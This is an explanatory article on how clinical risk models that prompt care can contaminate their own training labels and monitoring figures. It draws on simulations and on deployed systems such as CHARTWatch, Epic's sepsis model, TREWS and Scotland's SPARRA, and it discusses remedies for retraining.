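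Retraining treats the recorded outcome as the one the model should have predicted. If care prompted by an alert has been preventing events, the new model will give similar patients low scores, and staff may stop giving that care.

Much of the evidence on this problem comes from simulations. Researchers take archived or synthetic patient records, set rules for how staff respond to the model and how that response changes outcomes, and then retrain the model repeatedly. Unlike hospitals, they know what would have happened to each patient without the model, so they can compare every version's predictions with those outcomes.

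### An alert that comes and goes

Suppose the model in the example of a thousand patients triggers an alert when the predicted risk reaches 30%. Each year a thousand new patients arrive with the same mix of risks, and the hospital then retrains the model on that year's records. In the first year, the model gives the 200 high-risk patients a score of 40%, staff treat all of them, and 20% have the event. The retrained model therefore gives the next year's high-risk patients a score of 20%. No alert fires, nobody treats them, and 40% have the event. After the next retraining, the score returns to 40% and the alerts resume.

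| Year | Score of the high-risk group | Alert | Events among the 200 | O:E, all patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | On | 40 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 20% | Off | 80 | 1.50 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 40% | On | 40 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 20% | Off | 80 | 1.50 | 0.77 |

If the hospital had kept the first model, this group would have had 40 events every year. Updating the model causes 40 extra events every second year. Yet each new model is perfectly calibrated on the records used to fit it, so it would pass a standard check before release. The AUC is also higher in the years when the alert is off and more patients are harmed.

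Pooling old and new records delays the cycle but does not prevent it. If the hospital has one year of records from before the alert and adds each new year to them, the average event rate in the high-risk group is 30% after the first year of alerts, just enough to keep the alert on. After the second year it is 26.7%, and the alert turns off. From then on the score stays near the threshold, and the alert is off every other year. With ten years of earlier records, the alert would first be off in year 12.

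### When repeated updates settle down

Real staff rarely respond to a score as abruptly as this. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed the more general case where care varies smoothly with the score. In their framework, each of a series of deployments starts with the model computing a score from the patient's features. Staff respond by changing some of those features, for example by adjusting a drug, and the outcome depends on the patient's condition afterwards. In "naive updating", analysts fit the next model to the original features and the final outcomes, ignoring what staff did in between.

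For a single group of patients, the next model's prediction is the observed risk under the current one. The previous section's formula gives it, with separate symbols for the usual-care risk, u, and the current prediction, p, because the two may now differ:

next p = u[1 − t(p)(1 − r)].

In the previous section's example of a stable prediction, staff treated a share of the group equal to the predicted risk. From an initial prediction of 40%, successive updates give 32%, 33.6% and 33.3%, where the prediction stays. Each update puts the prediction on the other side of the stable value, a fifth as far away as before, because raising the prediction by 1 percentage point lowers the event rate by 0.2 points.

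The result changes if staff respond more sharply to predicted risk. Suppose they treat nobody at a predicted risk of 25% or below, everybody at 35% or above, and a steadily rising share in between. A prediction of 30% would be stable, since staff would treat half the group and 30% would have the event. But each 1-point rise in the prediction lowers the event rate by 2 points, so a small error doubles with each update. A model that starts at 31% next predicts 28%, then 34%, 22% and 40%, after which it alternates between 20% and 40%.

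Liley and colleagues find that, in their general framework, successive scores can either converge or settle into a stable oscillation between two values. There are only two values because a higher prediction always leads to fewer events, and so to a lower prediction next time. Over two updates these reversals cancel, so every second prediction moves steadily in one direction toward a limit. The scores converge if the odd-numbered and even-numbered models share a limit, and otherwise alternate between two limits.

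Liley and colleagues argue that neither oscillation nor convergence is desirable. The table of alternating years shows the harm from oscillation. Convergence is safer, but the converged score of 33.3% in the gentler example still understates the group's usual-care risk of 40%.

Simulations also show that a better-fitted model can have worse measured performance. A crude model that gave all thousand patients the average risk of 12% would never trigger the 30% alert, so 120 of them would have the event and the O:E ratio would be 1.0. The accurate model prevents 40 of those events, which lowers its ratio to 0.67. A hospital that chose between the two on calibration after deployment would choose the crude model, which prevents no events.

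One remedy they propose is to model the interventions explicitly, which requires good records of what staff did and why. Another is to retrain on a hold-out set of patients whose care the score does not influence. They also describe "successive adjuvancy", in a part of the paper that was not peer reviewed. In this approach, the hospital keeps using the old score and adds the new one as a supplement, so the new score measures the risk remaining after staff have acted on the old one. In the thousand patients, a remaining risk of 20% would then be a reason to consider further treatment, not to withdraw the treatment already in place.

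### When false alarms come true

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated retraining a model when its wrong predictions cause the outcome. They built models to predict death from 47 features, using 31,269 intensive-care stays of at least 48 hours from MIMIC-IV, an archive of stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 1996 to 2019. About 10% of the patients died.

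The simulation's rule for altering outcomes came from end-of-life care, where a wrong prediction of death can come true because doctors stop treatment. The simulation therefore changed the label of some falsely flagged survivors to death. It did not change the labels of missed deaths, on the assumption that those patients would have died even with treatment. The key measure is the false positive rate (1 minus specificity), which is the share of survivors whom the model flags.

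A model updated every year on clean labels did much better than one trained on the first two years and never updated, but the static model did better when the labels were contaminated. With a logistic regression, the false positive rate on untouched test patients kept rising over repeated updates while the AUC remained stable. Retraining shifted the boundary between flagged and unflagged patients, so the model wrongly flagged more survivors, but it barely changed how the model ranked patients.

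The effect of retraining depended heavily on the size of the original training set. In one experiment with a fixed threshold, the false positive rate of a model trained on 100 patients rose from 5% to 25% after 40 new patients, while that of a model trained on 1,000 patients was still 5% after 440. Models fitted to only 100 patients are unstable for other reasons too, but having many unaltered records does dilute the altered ones.

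The most extreme setting, in which clinicians always trust the model, is far from ordinary practice. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die anyway and the model falsely flags 20% of the 900 survivors, those 180 patients also die under this setting. Mortality rises from 10% to 28% in the first round, which any intensive-care unit would notice. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis.

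However, it exposes a problem with their advice to watch the false positive rate because the AUC is misleading. Under full trust, every flagged patient dies, so the hospital's records would show a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. Only someone who knew which patients would otherwise have survived could see the simulated rise in the false positive rate.

The researchers also simulated clinicians who trusted the model less. In one version, clinicians followed the model between 50% and 90% of the time and otherwise used their own judgement. This slowed the growth in false positives considerably, and the clinicians' own error rate, which the researchers varied from 1% to 20%, mattered much less than the model's. In another version, trust equalled 1 minus the model's latest false positive rate, so clinicians trusted the model less when that rate rose. This helped with XGBoost but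 not with a random forest (both methods combine many decision trees). The forest's threshold rose with each update, so its false positive rate on the original training patients fell, and the simulated clinicians trusted it more. Adjusting trust this way also depended on records of patients the model had never influenced, which the researchers used to calculate the false positive rate.

### Which ways of updating limit the damage

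Two years later, the same team published *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022). They used the Boston records again, added two non-medical datasets for comparison, and assumed that every false positive changes the label. They point out that a silent trial, in which a model runs with its predictions hidden from clinicians, cannot reveal error amplification because nobody acts on the errors.

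The choice of alert threshold affected the model's later performance. On the Boston data, the threshold that maximised the F1 score, a common measure that combines PPV and sensitivity, gave an initial false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold cut this to 9% and lowered the initial F1 score slightly, but the model's average AUC after 2002 was higher. Overriding errors helped even more than avoiding them. A model with a 20% false positive rate whose errors were overridden half the time deteriorated less than a model with a 10% rate whose errors always took effect, although about the same number of labels changed at the first update.

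Retraining on altered outcomes degraded complex models more than simple ones. At an initial false positive rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than a logistic regression, because it was flexible enough to fit the false labels. With correct labels, the same network eventually did better than the regression. Standard techniques that limit a network's flexibility substantially reduced this deterioration.

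Discarding old records was risky in both of the team's papers. In 2020, refitting on the past year alone was one of the worst strategies, although earlier work on clean labels had found it the best way to adapt to a new records system. In 2022, frequent updates did no more harm than occasional ones when the hospital kept all its data, but they were significantly worse when a sliding window dropped the older records. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, found a similar weakness without any contamination. They simulated successive updates of a model that predicts weeks of severe high blood sugar in 496 young people with type 1 diabetes. Retraining on the latest batch alone made AUC less stable than retraining on all past data, and it produced larger differences in accuracy between social groups. These results favor keeping old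 records, although doing so only delayed the problem in the cycle of alternating alerts.

The team also tested ways of cleaning the new records before retraining.

| Remedy | 2020 simulations | 2022 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every patient the model flagged | Best, close to removing only the known false labels | Best |
| Drop a random selection of positive labels, to offset the excess | Nearly as good | Not tested |
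| Drop the flagged patients with the lowest scores | Worse than dropping at random | Some benefit |
| Give less weight to records that conflict with a clean validation set | Not tested | Next best, but slow to compute |
| Adjust the fitted risks for a known rate of false labels | Not tested | Third, and cheap to compute |

The last method, Hausman rescaling, accounts for wrongly recorded outcomes during training. If 20% of survivors are wrongly recorded as deaths, a patient with a 10% risk of dying has a 28% chance of being recorded as dead. The method compares the 28% with the records during training but keeps 10% as the prediction. Methods that tried to identify individual false labels did poorly, and on one of the non-medical datasets none did better than chance.

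Dropping every flagged patient prevents the model from learning about changes in the high-risk group, a drawback these results don't fully show. Among the thousand patients, it would leave no new records for that group, so the retrained model could only repeat the 40% risk it had learned from older records. This would preserve the alert, but the model could never learn that a new drug, for example, had lowered the group's usual-care risk to 20%. Adam and colleagues add that the method improved the AUC on the Boston data even without a feedback loop, so some of its success may be unrelated to contamination. Colacci, who retrained CHARTWatch after deployment, suggests only that removing potentially confounded outcomes may help.

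Adam and colleagues also propose that, for a random fraction of patients, clinicians record their opinion just before seeing the prediction and again just after. The difference would show how much the model had influenced them, and analysts could leave out patients whose predictions seemed unreliable.

### When one model changes another's data

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated cases in which staff respond to an alert and prevent the predicted event. They used 130,000 intensive-care admissions from Beth Israel Deaconess and the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, with models predicting death and models predicting acute kidney injury. They varied adherence (how often clinicians act on a prediction) and effectiveness (how often the action prevents the outcome).

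The researchers first simulated retraining a single mortality model after a period of use. With sensitivity held at 90%, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, depending on the settings. For example, if 900 of 1,000 patients survive and specificity falls from 80% to 60%, a loss within that range, the number of survivors who trigger a false alarm doubles from 180 to 360.

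Retraining can damage the ranking of patients as well as the predicted risks. If treatment had cut risk by 90% in the thousand patients, the new model would have learned a risk of 4% for the high-risk group and 5% for everyone else. Once the alerts stopped and the high-risk group's event rate returned to 40%, the AUC would be 0.23, far worse than chance.

In the next simulation, the hospital was already using a kidney-injury model when it built a mortality model. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, even though no one had acted on its predictions. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, a press release about the study, explains the mechanism with sepsis. Some patients who develop sepsis die of it, so a model that helps staff prevent sepsis also prevents deaths. This changes the relationship between patients' characteristics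 and death in the records used to build a later mortality model.

The new model is accurate only while staff keep responding to the old model's alert. Suppose a quarter of the events in the thousand patients are fatal, and the alert reduces deaths among the 200 high-risk patients from 20 to 10. A mortality model built while the alert is running will predict a 5% risk of death for this group. If the hospital later switches the alert off, the true risk rises to 10%, but the model will still predict 5%.

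Two models running at the same time can also interfere with each other directly. Suppose a patient has high scores for both kidney injury and death. Staff respond to the kidney alert by stopping a harmful drug, which lowers both risks, but the predicted risk of death still reflects blood results from before the change. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation, each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. According to the press release, the remedy is to predict again from fresh data, which can be costly or impractical.

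This makes monitoring even harder, because a team watching only the mortality model would see its accuracy fall with no change in the model or in how staff respond to it. The NPV is no longer reliable either, because the kidney alert may prompt treatment for patients the mortality model did not flag. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that maintained performance in every setting. They recommend that hospitals track which patients' care a model has influenced, so that later analysts at least know which outcomes it may have altered.

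### Opposite assumptions, similar symptoms

Both groups of researchers used records from the same Boston hospital and report more false alarms after retraining, but their simulated models err in opposite directions.

| | Adam and colleagues | Vaid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that change outcomes | False alarms | Correct alerts |
| Change in the label | Survival becomes death | Death becomes survival |
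| Effect on the recorded death rate | Rises | Falls |
| What the retrained model learns | Some low-risk patients are at high risk | Some high-risk patients are at low risk |

In Adam's simulations, false alarms increase because the retrained model predicts too many deaths. Vaid's retrained mortality model predicts too few deaths among the patients whom staff helped. It also produces more false alarms, probably because its sensitivity is fixed at 90%. Once the scores of some very sick patients have fallen, catching 90% of deaths requires a lower threshold, which also flags more survivors. A hospital that kept the old threshold would instead miss patients who need help, as in the second year of the alternating alert.

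Safeguards designed for alerts that add recorded events can fail when alerts prevent events. To detect a feedback loop, the 2020 paper proposes testing whether sensitivity has risen significantly since deployment, because false alarms that come true count as correctly predicted events. In the thousand patients, prevention lowers sensitivity from 67% to 50%, so a test for a rise would not detect it. Hausman rescaling has a term for events recorded as non-events, which Adam and colleagues set to zero. For a preventive alert, that term would have to be the share of events the alert prevented, which the hospital does not know. The 2022 paper excludes prevention by correct alerts from its definition of error amplification and says that such prevention needs different methods.

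Vaid's assumption fits most alerts on general wards better, because they are meant to bring more care to sick patients. Adam's assumption fits decisions to limit treatment or ration intensive-care beds. If an alert both prevents events and adds positive labels through extra testing, retraining might leave predictions about right on average but too low for patients whom treatment helped and too high for those who were only tested.

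These studies cannot show how often real alerts change outcomes, because each one assumes a rate. The loss of 9% to 39% applies to the levels of adherence and effectiveness that Vaid and colleagues chose to simulate, and is not an estimate of the effect of retraining in a typical hospital. The simulated hospitals also retrain on a schedule, and nobody investigates why the model has stopped flagging patients who used to trigger alerts. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know in advance how often clinicians will follow a model's recommendations or how well the resulting treatment will work.

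## What has been observed in hospitals that switched models on

The simulations relied on assumptions about how often staff act on an alert and how often their action prevents the event. A hospital that has switched a model on can try to measure both. This is difficult because every clinician on the ward sees every alert, so there is no comparison group of current patients whose alerts were hidden. Researchers have instead compared alerted patients with patients from earlier years, patients on other wards, and patients whose doctors responded late. One team surveyed clinicians as each alert arrived.

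### How CHARTWatch reaches the ward

CHARTWatch, described in detail in *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022), runs on the general internal medicine ward at St. Michael's, which has 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year. Every hour it collects each patient's age, sex, blood results and vital signs and estimates the risk of death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. A flexible regression first turns the readings from each six-hour window into a score. A second regression then takes into account how much that score has changed since the last window and since admission.

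The system sorts patients into high, medium and low risk. Clinicians wanted no more than about two false alerts for each correct one, so the team chose thresholds that gave a PPV of 40% and an NPV of 99% on older records. When a patient enters the high-risk group, the ward doctors and the charge nurse get a message on their phones. The same patient cannot trigger another alert for 48 hours. Over the first 19 months, the system sent an average of 2.6 alerts a day for about 84 patients.

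The risk groups also appear on the list doctors use to hand over patients. Charge nurses receive them by email twice a day and try to assign the most experienced nurses to the sickest patients. The palliative care team gets a daily list of patients who have just become high risk. A low-risk patient at St. Michael's may therefore get a less experienced nurse because of the model, which makes the NPV less dependable than in the worked example, where unflagged patients received the care they would have had anyway.

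The alerts can also change the model's inputs. CHARTWatch's predictors include the time since each test or vital sign was last measured, and nurses following its protocol check a patient's vital signs every four hours after an alert. The extra checks change the next score even if the patient's condition hasn't changed.

Pou-Prom and colleagues used those checks to measure how often staff followed the protocol. On average, staff made them after 65% of alerts in the first few months and 74% by early 2022. These figures suggest that staff took the alerts seriously, but taking a patient's blood pressure on schedule doesn't necessarily prevent harm.

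### Deaths before and after the alerts

In a 2024 paper in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, Verma, Stukel and colleagues evaluated CHARTWatch. They compared patients admitted to one ward between November 2020 and June 2022, when the alerts were on, with patients admitted there between November 2016 and June 2020. To make the groups comparable, they gave the most weight to patients whose characteristics could have placed them in either period. They also looked at the cardiology, respirology and nephrology units, where clinicians received no alerts. The main outcome was non-palliative death in hospital.

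| Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All general medicine | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| All comparison units | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63–1.28) |
| General medicine, at least one alert | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.69 (0.46–1.02) |
| Comparison units, at least one alert calculated but not sent | 10.6% | 10.4% | 0.98 (0.60–1.59) |

The 26% reduction in the headline of Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), the hospital network's announcement, comes from the first row. Its interval runs from a 45% reduction to no reduction. Deaths also fell slightly on the comparison units. Verma and colleagues compared the change in general medicine with the change on those units, a method called difference-in-differences. They found a relative risk of 0.79, with an interval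 of 0.50 to 1.24, so the alerts could have halved deaths or raised them by almost a quarter.

The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises emergency medicine research, calculated that the main result would not have been statistically significant if seven patients had had a different outcome. It also noted that the pandemic may have affected the results, that staff may have behaved differently because they knew they were being studied, and that four of the paper's authors co-invented CHARTWatch and may gain a stake in the company that acquired it. The podcast's host and its guest reviewer, who works for the same hospital network, broadly accepted the paper's cautious conclusion but wanted a randomised trial at several hospitals before using the system in an emergency department.

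The third row is the most informative for monitoring. Verma and colleagues ran the model over the old records, so the "before" group consists of patients who would have triggered an alert had the model been in use. Their death rate of 10.3% estimates the risk under usual care, which can't be measured from outcomes recorded after deployment. If the alerts caused the whole drop to 7.1%, a model that correctly predicted the old death rate would now appear to overestimate deaths in this group by about 45%. The death rate barely changed among similar patients whose clinicians received no alerts (fourth row), which gives some support to the idea that the alerts caused the drop.

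One reason for caution is that the developers built CHARTWatch from the ward's own admissions between April 2011 and December 2019, which cover 38 of the 43 months in the "before" period. Models tend to pick out high-risk patients better in the records used to build them than in new ones, so this overlap alone could have raised the earlier death rate among flagged patients. The effect is probably small for a fairly simple model, but the comparison units cannot correct for it because their patients were not in the development data.

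The second reason is that alerts could reduce the number of recorded non-palliative deaths without anyone living longer. CHARTWatch sends the palliative care team a list of high-risk patients, and if a consultation leads a dying patient to choose comfort care, the later death would presumably no longer count as non-palliative. According to *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*, a trade-press summary of a 2025 study by Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues, new orders about resuscitation rose from 2.7% to 27.5% among homeless patients after the system went live, with no significant change among other patients. The study also found more frequent vital sign checks and more antibiotic use, but no significant change in overall mortality in any social group it examined. It had no data on how clinicians engaged with the alerts, so it could not trace these changes to particular responses.

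### One hundred alerts

Colacci tried to measure directly how often a CHARTWatch alert prevents deterioration, which the poster reporting the work calls the effective intervention rate. For 100 consecutive alerts, the team surveyed clinicians in real time and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected the alert in 36 cases, agreed with it in 30 and disagreed with it in 34. Whether they agreed was associated with what they did next. An alert may not change care at all if it only confirms what a doctor already suspected or if the doctor rejects it, so contamination could be much rarer than alerts.

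The team then retrained models on outcomes altered at effective intervention rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, with the model catching 70% of events. In a second set of runs, they fixed the rate at 35% and varied the share of events caught from 25% to 75%. They also varied the type of model and the frequency of retraining. The 10% setting was closest to what they had observed on the ward. For CHARTWatch, they estimated that contamination would lower the AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but that the losses would add up. If each retraining lowered the AUC by 2 percentage points, five of them would reduce an AUC of 0.76 to 0.66.

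This is the most direct estimate available of how much a live alert changes the outcomes recorded as its labels, and the effect is much smaller than in the worst simulated cases. But if about 28 of the 100 patients would have deteriorated without an alert, 10% is only three people. Reviewers also had to judge from charts what would have happened to those three without the alert, and the poster doesn't explain how they decided. The 10% figure is well below the 31% adjusted fall in deaths among alerted patients in Verma's study, although that study's interval is wide enough to include it. The outcomes also differ, because deterioration includes transfer to intensive care.

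A small loss of AUC can still matter. If care prompted by alerts prevented 10% of outcomes, a retrained model would give a group with a 40% risk under usual care a score of about 36%, and patients just above the alert threshold would drop below it.

Colacci also tested retraining the model after deleting every patient who had an alert but no event, and concluded in the poster only that this may help. The method discards many correct records. CHARTWatch's PPV for death or intensive care was 26% after it went live, so among 1,000 alerted patients about 257 have the event and 743 do not. If the effective intervention rate were 10%, only 29 of those 743 would have avoided the event because of the alert. Deleting all 743 would remove those 29 misleading records along with 714 correct ones.

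The deletion also distorts the risks the model learns. In the example of the thousand patients, the hospital would delete the 160 flagged patients who had no event and keep the 40 who did. A model retrained only on the remaining records would learn that everyone in the flagged group has the event. It might still rank patients well, so a test based on the AUC could miss the problem. Adam's version of this remedy, which drops every flagged patient whatever the outcome, avoids this error but leaves no new data on the flagged group.

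Colacci's study appears to exist only as a poster so far. The CHARTWatch team had already raised the same concern in 2022, when Pou-Prom and colleagues warned that retraining could create a harmful feedback loop. They were considering proxy labels, so that the model would still classify certain patients as high risk even if they had avoided the event.

### Sepsis models that follow the doctor

Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, supplies a model that predicts sepsis. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews its record. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63. This gap cannot show whether alerts changed the outcomes, because patients, clinical practice and definitions of sepsis can all differ between hospitals.

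In 2024 Kamran and colleagues found that some of the model's accuracy came from information that existed only because a doctor was already worried about the patient. The AUC was 0.62 when they included every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they left out predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment.

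Yang and colleagues caution against attributing the whole difference between 0.62 and 0.47 to clinical judgement, because cutting off the later predictions also changes the mix of patients. The result may also not apply to newer versions. In an evaluation of an updated Epic model, the AUC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. But doctors' actions clearly contain a great deal of information. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative data and care-team activity performed nearly as well as published models that used full records.

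Once an alert is live, the care it prompts can raise the model's later scores and distort monitoring. Suppose an alert at noon leads a doctor to order a lactate test, and the model treats that order as a sign of danger, so its one o'clock score rises. If the patient later meets the criteria for sepsis, an analyst who counts every hourly prediction will count the one o'clock score as a second, more confident success, even though the first alert helped to produce it.

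The sepsis label has a similar weakness. Sepsis has no single definitive test, so researchers usually search the records for patients with both failing organs and suspected infection, which they infer from orders for cultures and antibiotics placed close together. A patient with failing organs whose doctor never suspects infection does not count as a case.

Suppose a sepsis model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and 120 of the flagged patients have failing organs. Without an alert, doctors order cultures and antibiotics for half of the 120, so the hospital records 60 cases and the PPV is 30%. The alert raises that share to 80%, so the hospital records 96 cases and the PPV rises to 48%, although no patient is any sicker. If there are another 40 recorded cases among the unflagged patients, sensitivity rises from 60% to 71% and the AUC from 0.72 to 0.79. Some of the 36 extra cases may be real infections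 that doctors used to miss, and others may be patients who received antibiotics they did not need, but the hospital records both as sepsis.

Alerts can also change when sepsis is recorded. Many studies date its onset partly by the first culture or antibiotic order, so an alert that prompts an earlier order also makes the recorded onset earlier. If early treatment prevents organ failure, the patient is not labeled as having sepsis. A sepsis alert can therefore create some positive labels and prevent others.

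A low risk score can also lead to care that makes the score look correct. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a "diagnostic deadlock", in which a model gives a low risk because a patient has had few tests, and the reassured clinician then puts off testing. It treats this as a danger to the patient, but a case missed for lack of tests also goes unrecorded, which raises the model's measured sensitivity, as in PSA screening.

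### Fast and slow responses to TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) also predicts sepsis, and it records when a clinician confirms an alert. In 2022 Adams, Henry and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on its use at five hospitals, where it had monitored 590,736 patients. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjusting for symptoms and severity, they found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

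Clinicians could see an alert for all of these patients, so the comparison is between faster and slower responses. It does not estimate what the hospitals would have achieved without TREWS.

Patients in the two groups may also have differed from the start. Doctors can easily confirm an alert for a patient with a fever, low blood pressure and an obvious chest infection. An older patient who is confused but has no fever may wait while doctors consider a stroke or a drug reaction, and may be more likely to die whatever they decide. Slow confirmation is also more likely on an overstretched ward, where other care may be worse. The bias could run the other way if doctors respond fastest to patients who look close to death. Adams and colleagues could adjust for the severity documented in the records, but not for everything a doctor noticed at the bedside.

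A sepsis label that depends on treatment could add to the difference. For example, if 180 of 1,000 patients who receive a prompt response die, mortality is 18%. If prompt attention also leads doctors to treat 200 milder patients who would not otherwise have counted as having sepsis, and 5 of them die, mortality in the group falls to 15.4% even though no lives were saved.

Even if prompt confirmation saves lives, it may not lower TREWS's measured accuracy much. TREWS predicts a sepsis diagnosis, and antibiotics can prevent a death without removing that diagnosis. The prevented deaths would instead distort the labels of any mortality model used at the same hospitals.

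### Replacing a score that doctors already use

In Scotland, contamination affected data from the whole country. Its SPARRA score predicts whether a person will have an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. The health service introduced the third version in 2012–13 and calculates it every month for almost the entire population. General practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and arrange extra care. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built a fourth version from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. GPs could see the third version and act on it throughout that period.

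Liley and colleagues recognised that version 4 could give low scores to people who had stayed out of hospital because their GPs followed them up, and that GPs might then stop the follow-up. The same danger appeared in the simulations.

The researchers favoured successive adjuvancy in principle, with GPs acting on the old score before they see the new one, but considered it impractical. They instead proposed showing GPs only the higher of the two scores. If version 3 gives a patient 40% and version 4 gives 25% because GPs have been preventing admissions, the GP still sees 40%. Using the higher score slightly worsened discrimination and calibration on the Scottish data.

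Taking the higher score protects patients from one error but allows another. If admissions for some condition have fallen since 2012 because of a better drug, version 4's lower score may be correct, but the rule will keep the outdated one. GPs would then spend time on people who no longer need it. This is probably the safer mistake for a score that prompts extra care, but it would not be for a score that doctors use to withhold treatment from patients with a high predicted risk.

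GPs' responses to the scores also affect the comparison between the two versions. Version 4 had an AUC of 0.799, against 0.781 for version 3, and was better calibrated where the two scores differed by more than 10 percentage points. Much of this improvement probably comes from better methods and richer data. But version 3 was meant to predict what would happen without a score, while version 4 was trained on outcomes that GPs had already influenced. If GPs prevent admissions among people with high version 3 scores, version 3's predictions will look too high and version 4's will look accurate, even where version 3 correctly predicted the risk under usual care.

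Nobody knows how large this effect is in Scotland. Because any GP can gain access to version 3, Liley and colleagues could not observe how the health service would perform without it. SPARRA's developers did take contamination seriously enough to change how they planned to release the national score.

### What accuracy before and after cannot separate

CHARTWatch is one of the few systems with published accuracy figures from both before and after clinicians began to see the alerts. Pou-Prom and colleagues ran it silently from January to May 2020, then tracked it in live use from August 2020 to March 2022. They scored it against a narrow outcome, death or transfer to intensive care, and a wider one that also includes transfers to palliative care and to a small unit on the ward for sicker patients.

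| Measure | Narrow outcome, silent | Narrow outcome, live | Wide outcome, silent | Wide outcome, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, event at any time in the stay | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| AUC, event within 48 hours | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| PPV | 17% | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Sensitivity of the high-risk group | 48% | 57% | 53% | 56% |

The researchers describe the model's performance as consistent, based on an AUC of 0.79 before and 0.76 after. The other rows are harder to interpret. The PPV rose by half for the narrow outcome and fell slightly for the wide one. If the alerts were preventing events, as in the example of the thousand patients, both the PPV and the sensitivity should have fallen.

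Transfer to intensive care is both an event the model predicts and a way for doctors to respond to its alerts, which could explain the rise. A doctor who takes an alert seriously may transfer a patient sooner, or transfer one who would otherwise have stayed on the ward, and the alert then counts as correct. The 2025 study of social groups found no significant change in these transfers, which is some evidence against a large effect, but the study was not limited to alerted patients.

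Other explanations are possible. The silent period lasted only five months and included the first wave of the pandemic, when the hospital reorganised the ward and moved patients elsewhere. The hospital had also recently changed its troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, and the team had to rescale the results. The two PPVs imply that about 13% of alerted admissions in the silent period had one of the extra events in the wide outcome but neither died nor went to intensive care, compared with fewer than 2% in the live period. This suggests a change in how the hospital used or recorded those transfers, but the accuracy figures cannot show whether the alerts caused it.

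A comparison is even less informative if it begins after staff have started using a score. Liley and colleagues trained a test model on data up to May 2014 and found that its accuracy held up until 2017. GPs could see version 3 of SPARRA throughout those years, so any steady effect of their responses was already in the test model's training data.

Davis and colleagues point out that most studies of how models perform over time avoid the problem by using registries or research datasets. Few use predictions from models running in live care. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, searched the literature up to November 2023 for methods of monitoring such models. They found 39 relevant sources, of which a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. Only nine described a method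 that had been tested or used in clinical practice, and the single guideline gave little advice on which measures or statistics to use.

The most common measures were the AUC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, usually with little justification. Andersen and colleagues note that a model can seem to lose accuracy because it affects the outcomes it predicts. Some hospitals could monitor the model's inputs and outputs instead, which requires no labels, but Andersen and colleagues warn that a shift in those is a poor guide to whether the predictions have become worse.

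At St. Michael's, a committee meets monthly to review CHARTWatch's sensitivity, its PPV, the number of alerts, the outcomes in each risk group and the vital-sign checks that follow an alert. Pou-Prom and colleagues discuss feedback loops as a danger in retraining the model, but not as a reason to doubt the monthly figures.

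## Correcting routine records with causal assumptions

Staff don't act on every alert. When a doctor sees an alert but decides against treatment, the outcome shows what happens to a flagged patient without it. Electronic records normally include both alerts and treatments, so analysts can find these patients and use their outcomes to estimate how accurate the model would look if its alerts had not changed care. But doctors had reasons for leaving these patients untreated, and analysts have to make assumptions about what those reasons were.

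### Scoring only the untreated patients

In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose staff treat 160 of the 200 flagged patients and none of the 800 unflagged ones. The 40 untreated flagged patients have 16 events, and the unflagged patients have 40. An analyst who keeps only the 840 untreated patients counts 56 events, a rate of 6.7%. If no one had been treated, the rate among all 1,000 would have been 12%.

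The treatment altered none of these 840 outcomes. The rate is too low because flagged patients make up 20% of the 1,000 patients but less than 5% of those left untreated.

| | All 1,000, as recorded | The 840 untreated | All 1,000, if nobody had treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 8.8% | 6.7% | 12% |
| PPV | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| NPV | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 55% | 29% | 67% |
| Specificity | 83% | 97% | 86% |
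| AUC | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| O:E | 0.73 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Dropping the treated patients corrects the PPV and the O:E ratio, but it makes the estimates of sensitivity and AUC less accurate than those from the raw records. The PPV depends only on the outcomes of flagged patients, regardless of how many there are. Sensitivity and the AUC also depend on the mix of high-risk and low-risk patients, and dropping the treated patients removes most of the high-risk ones.

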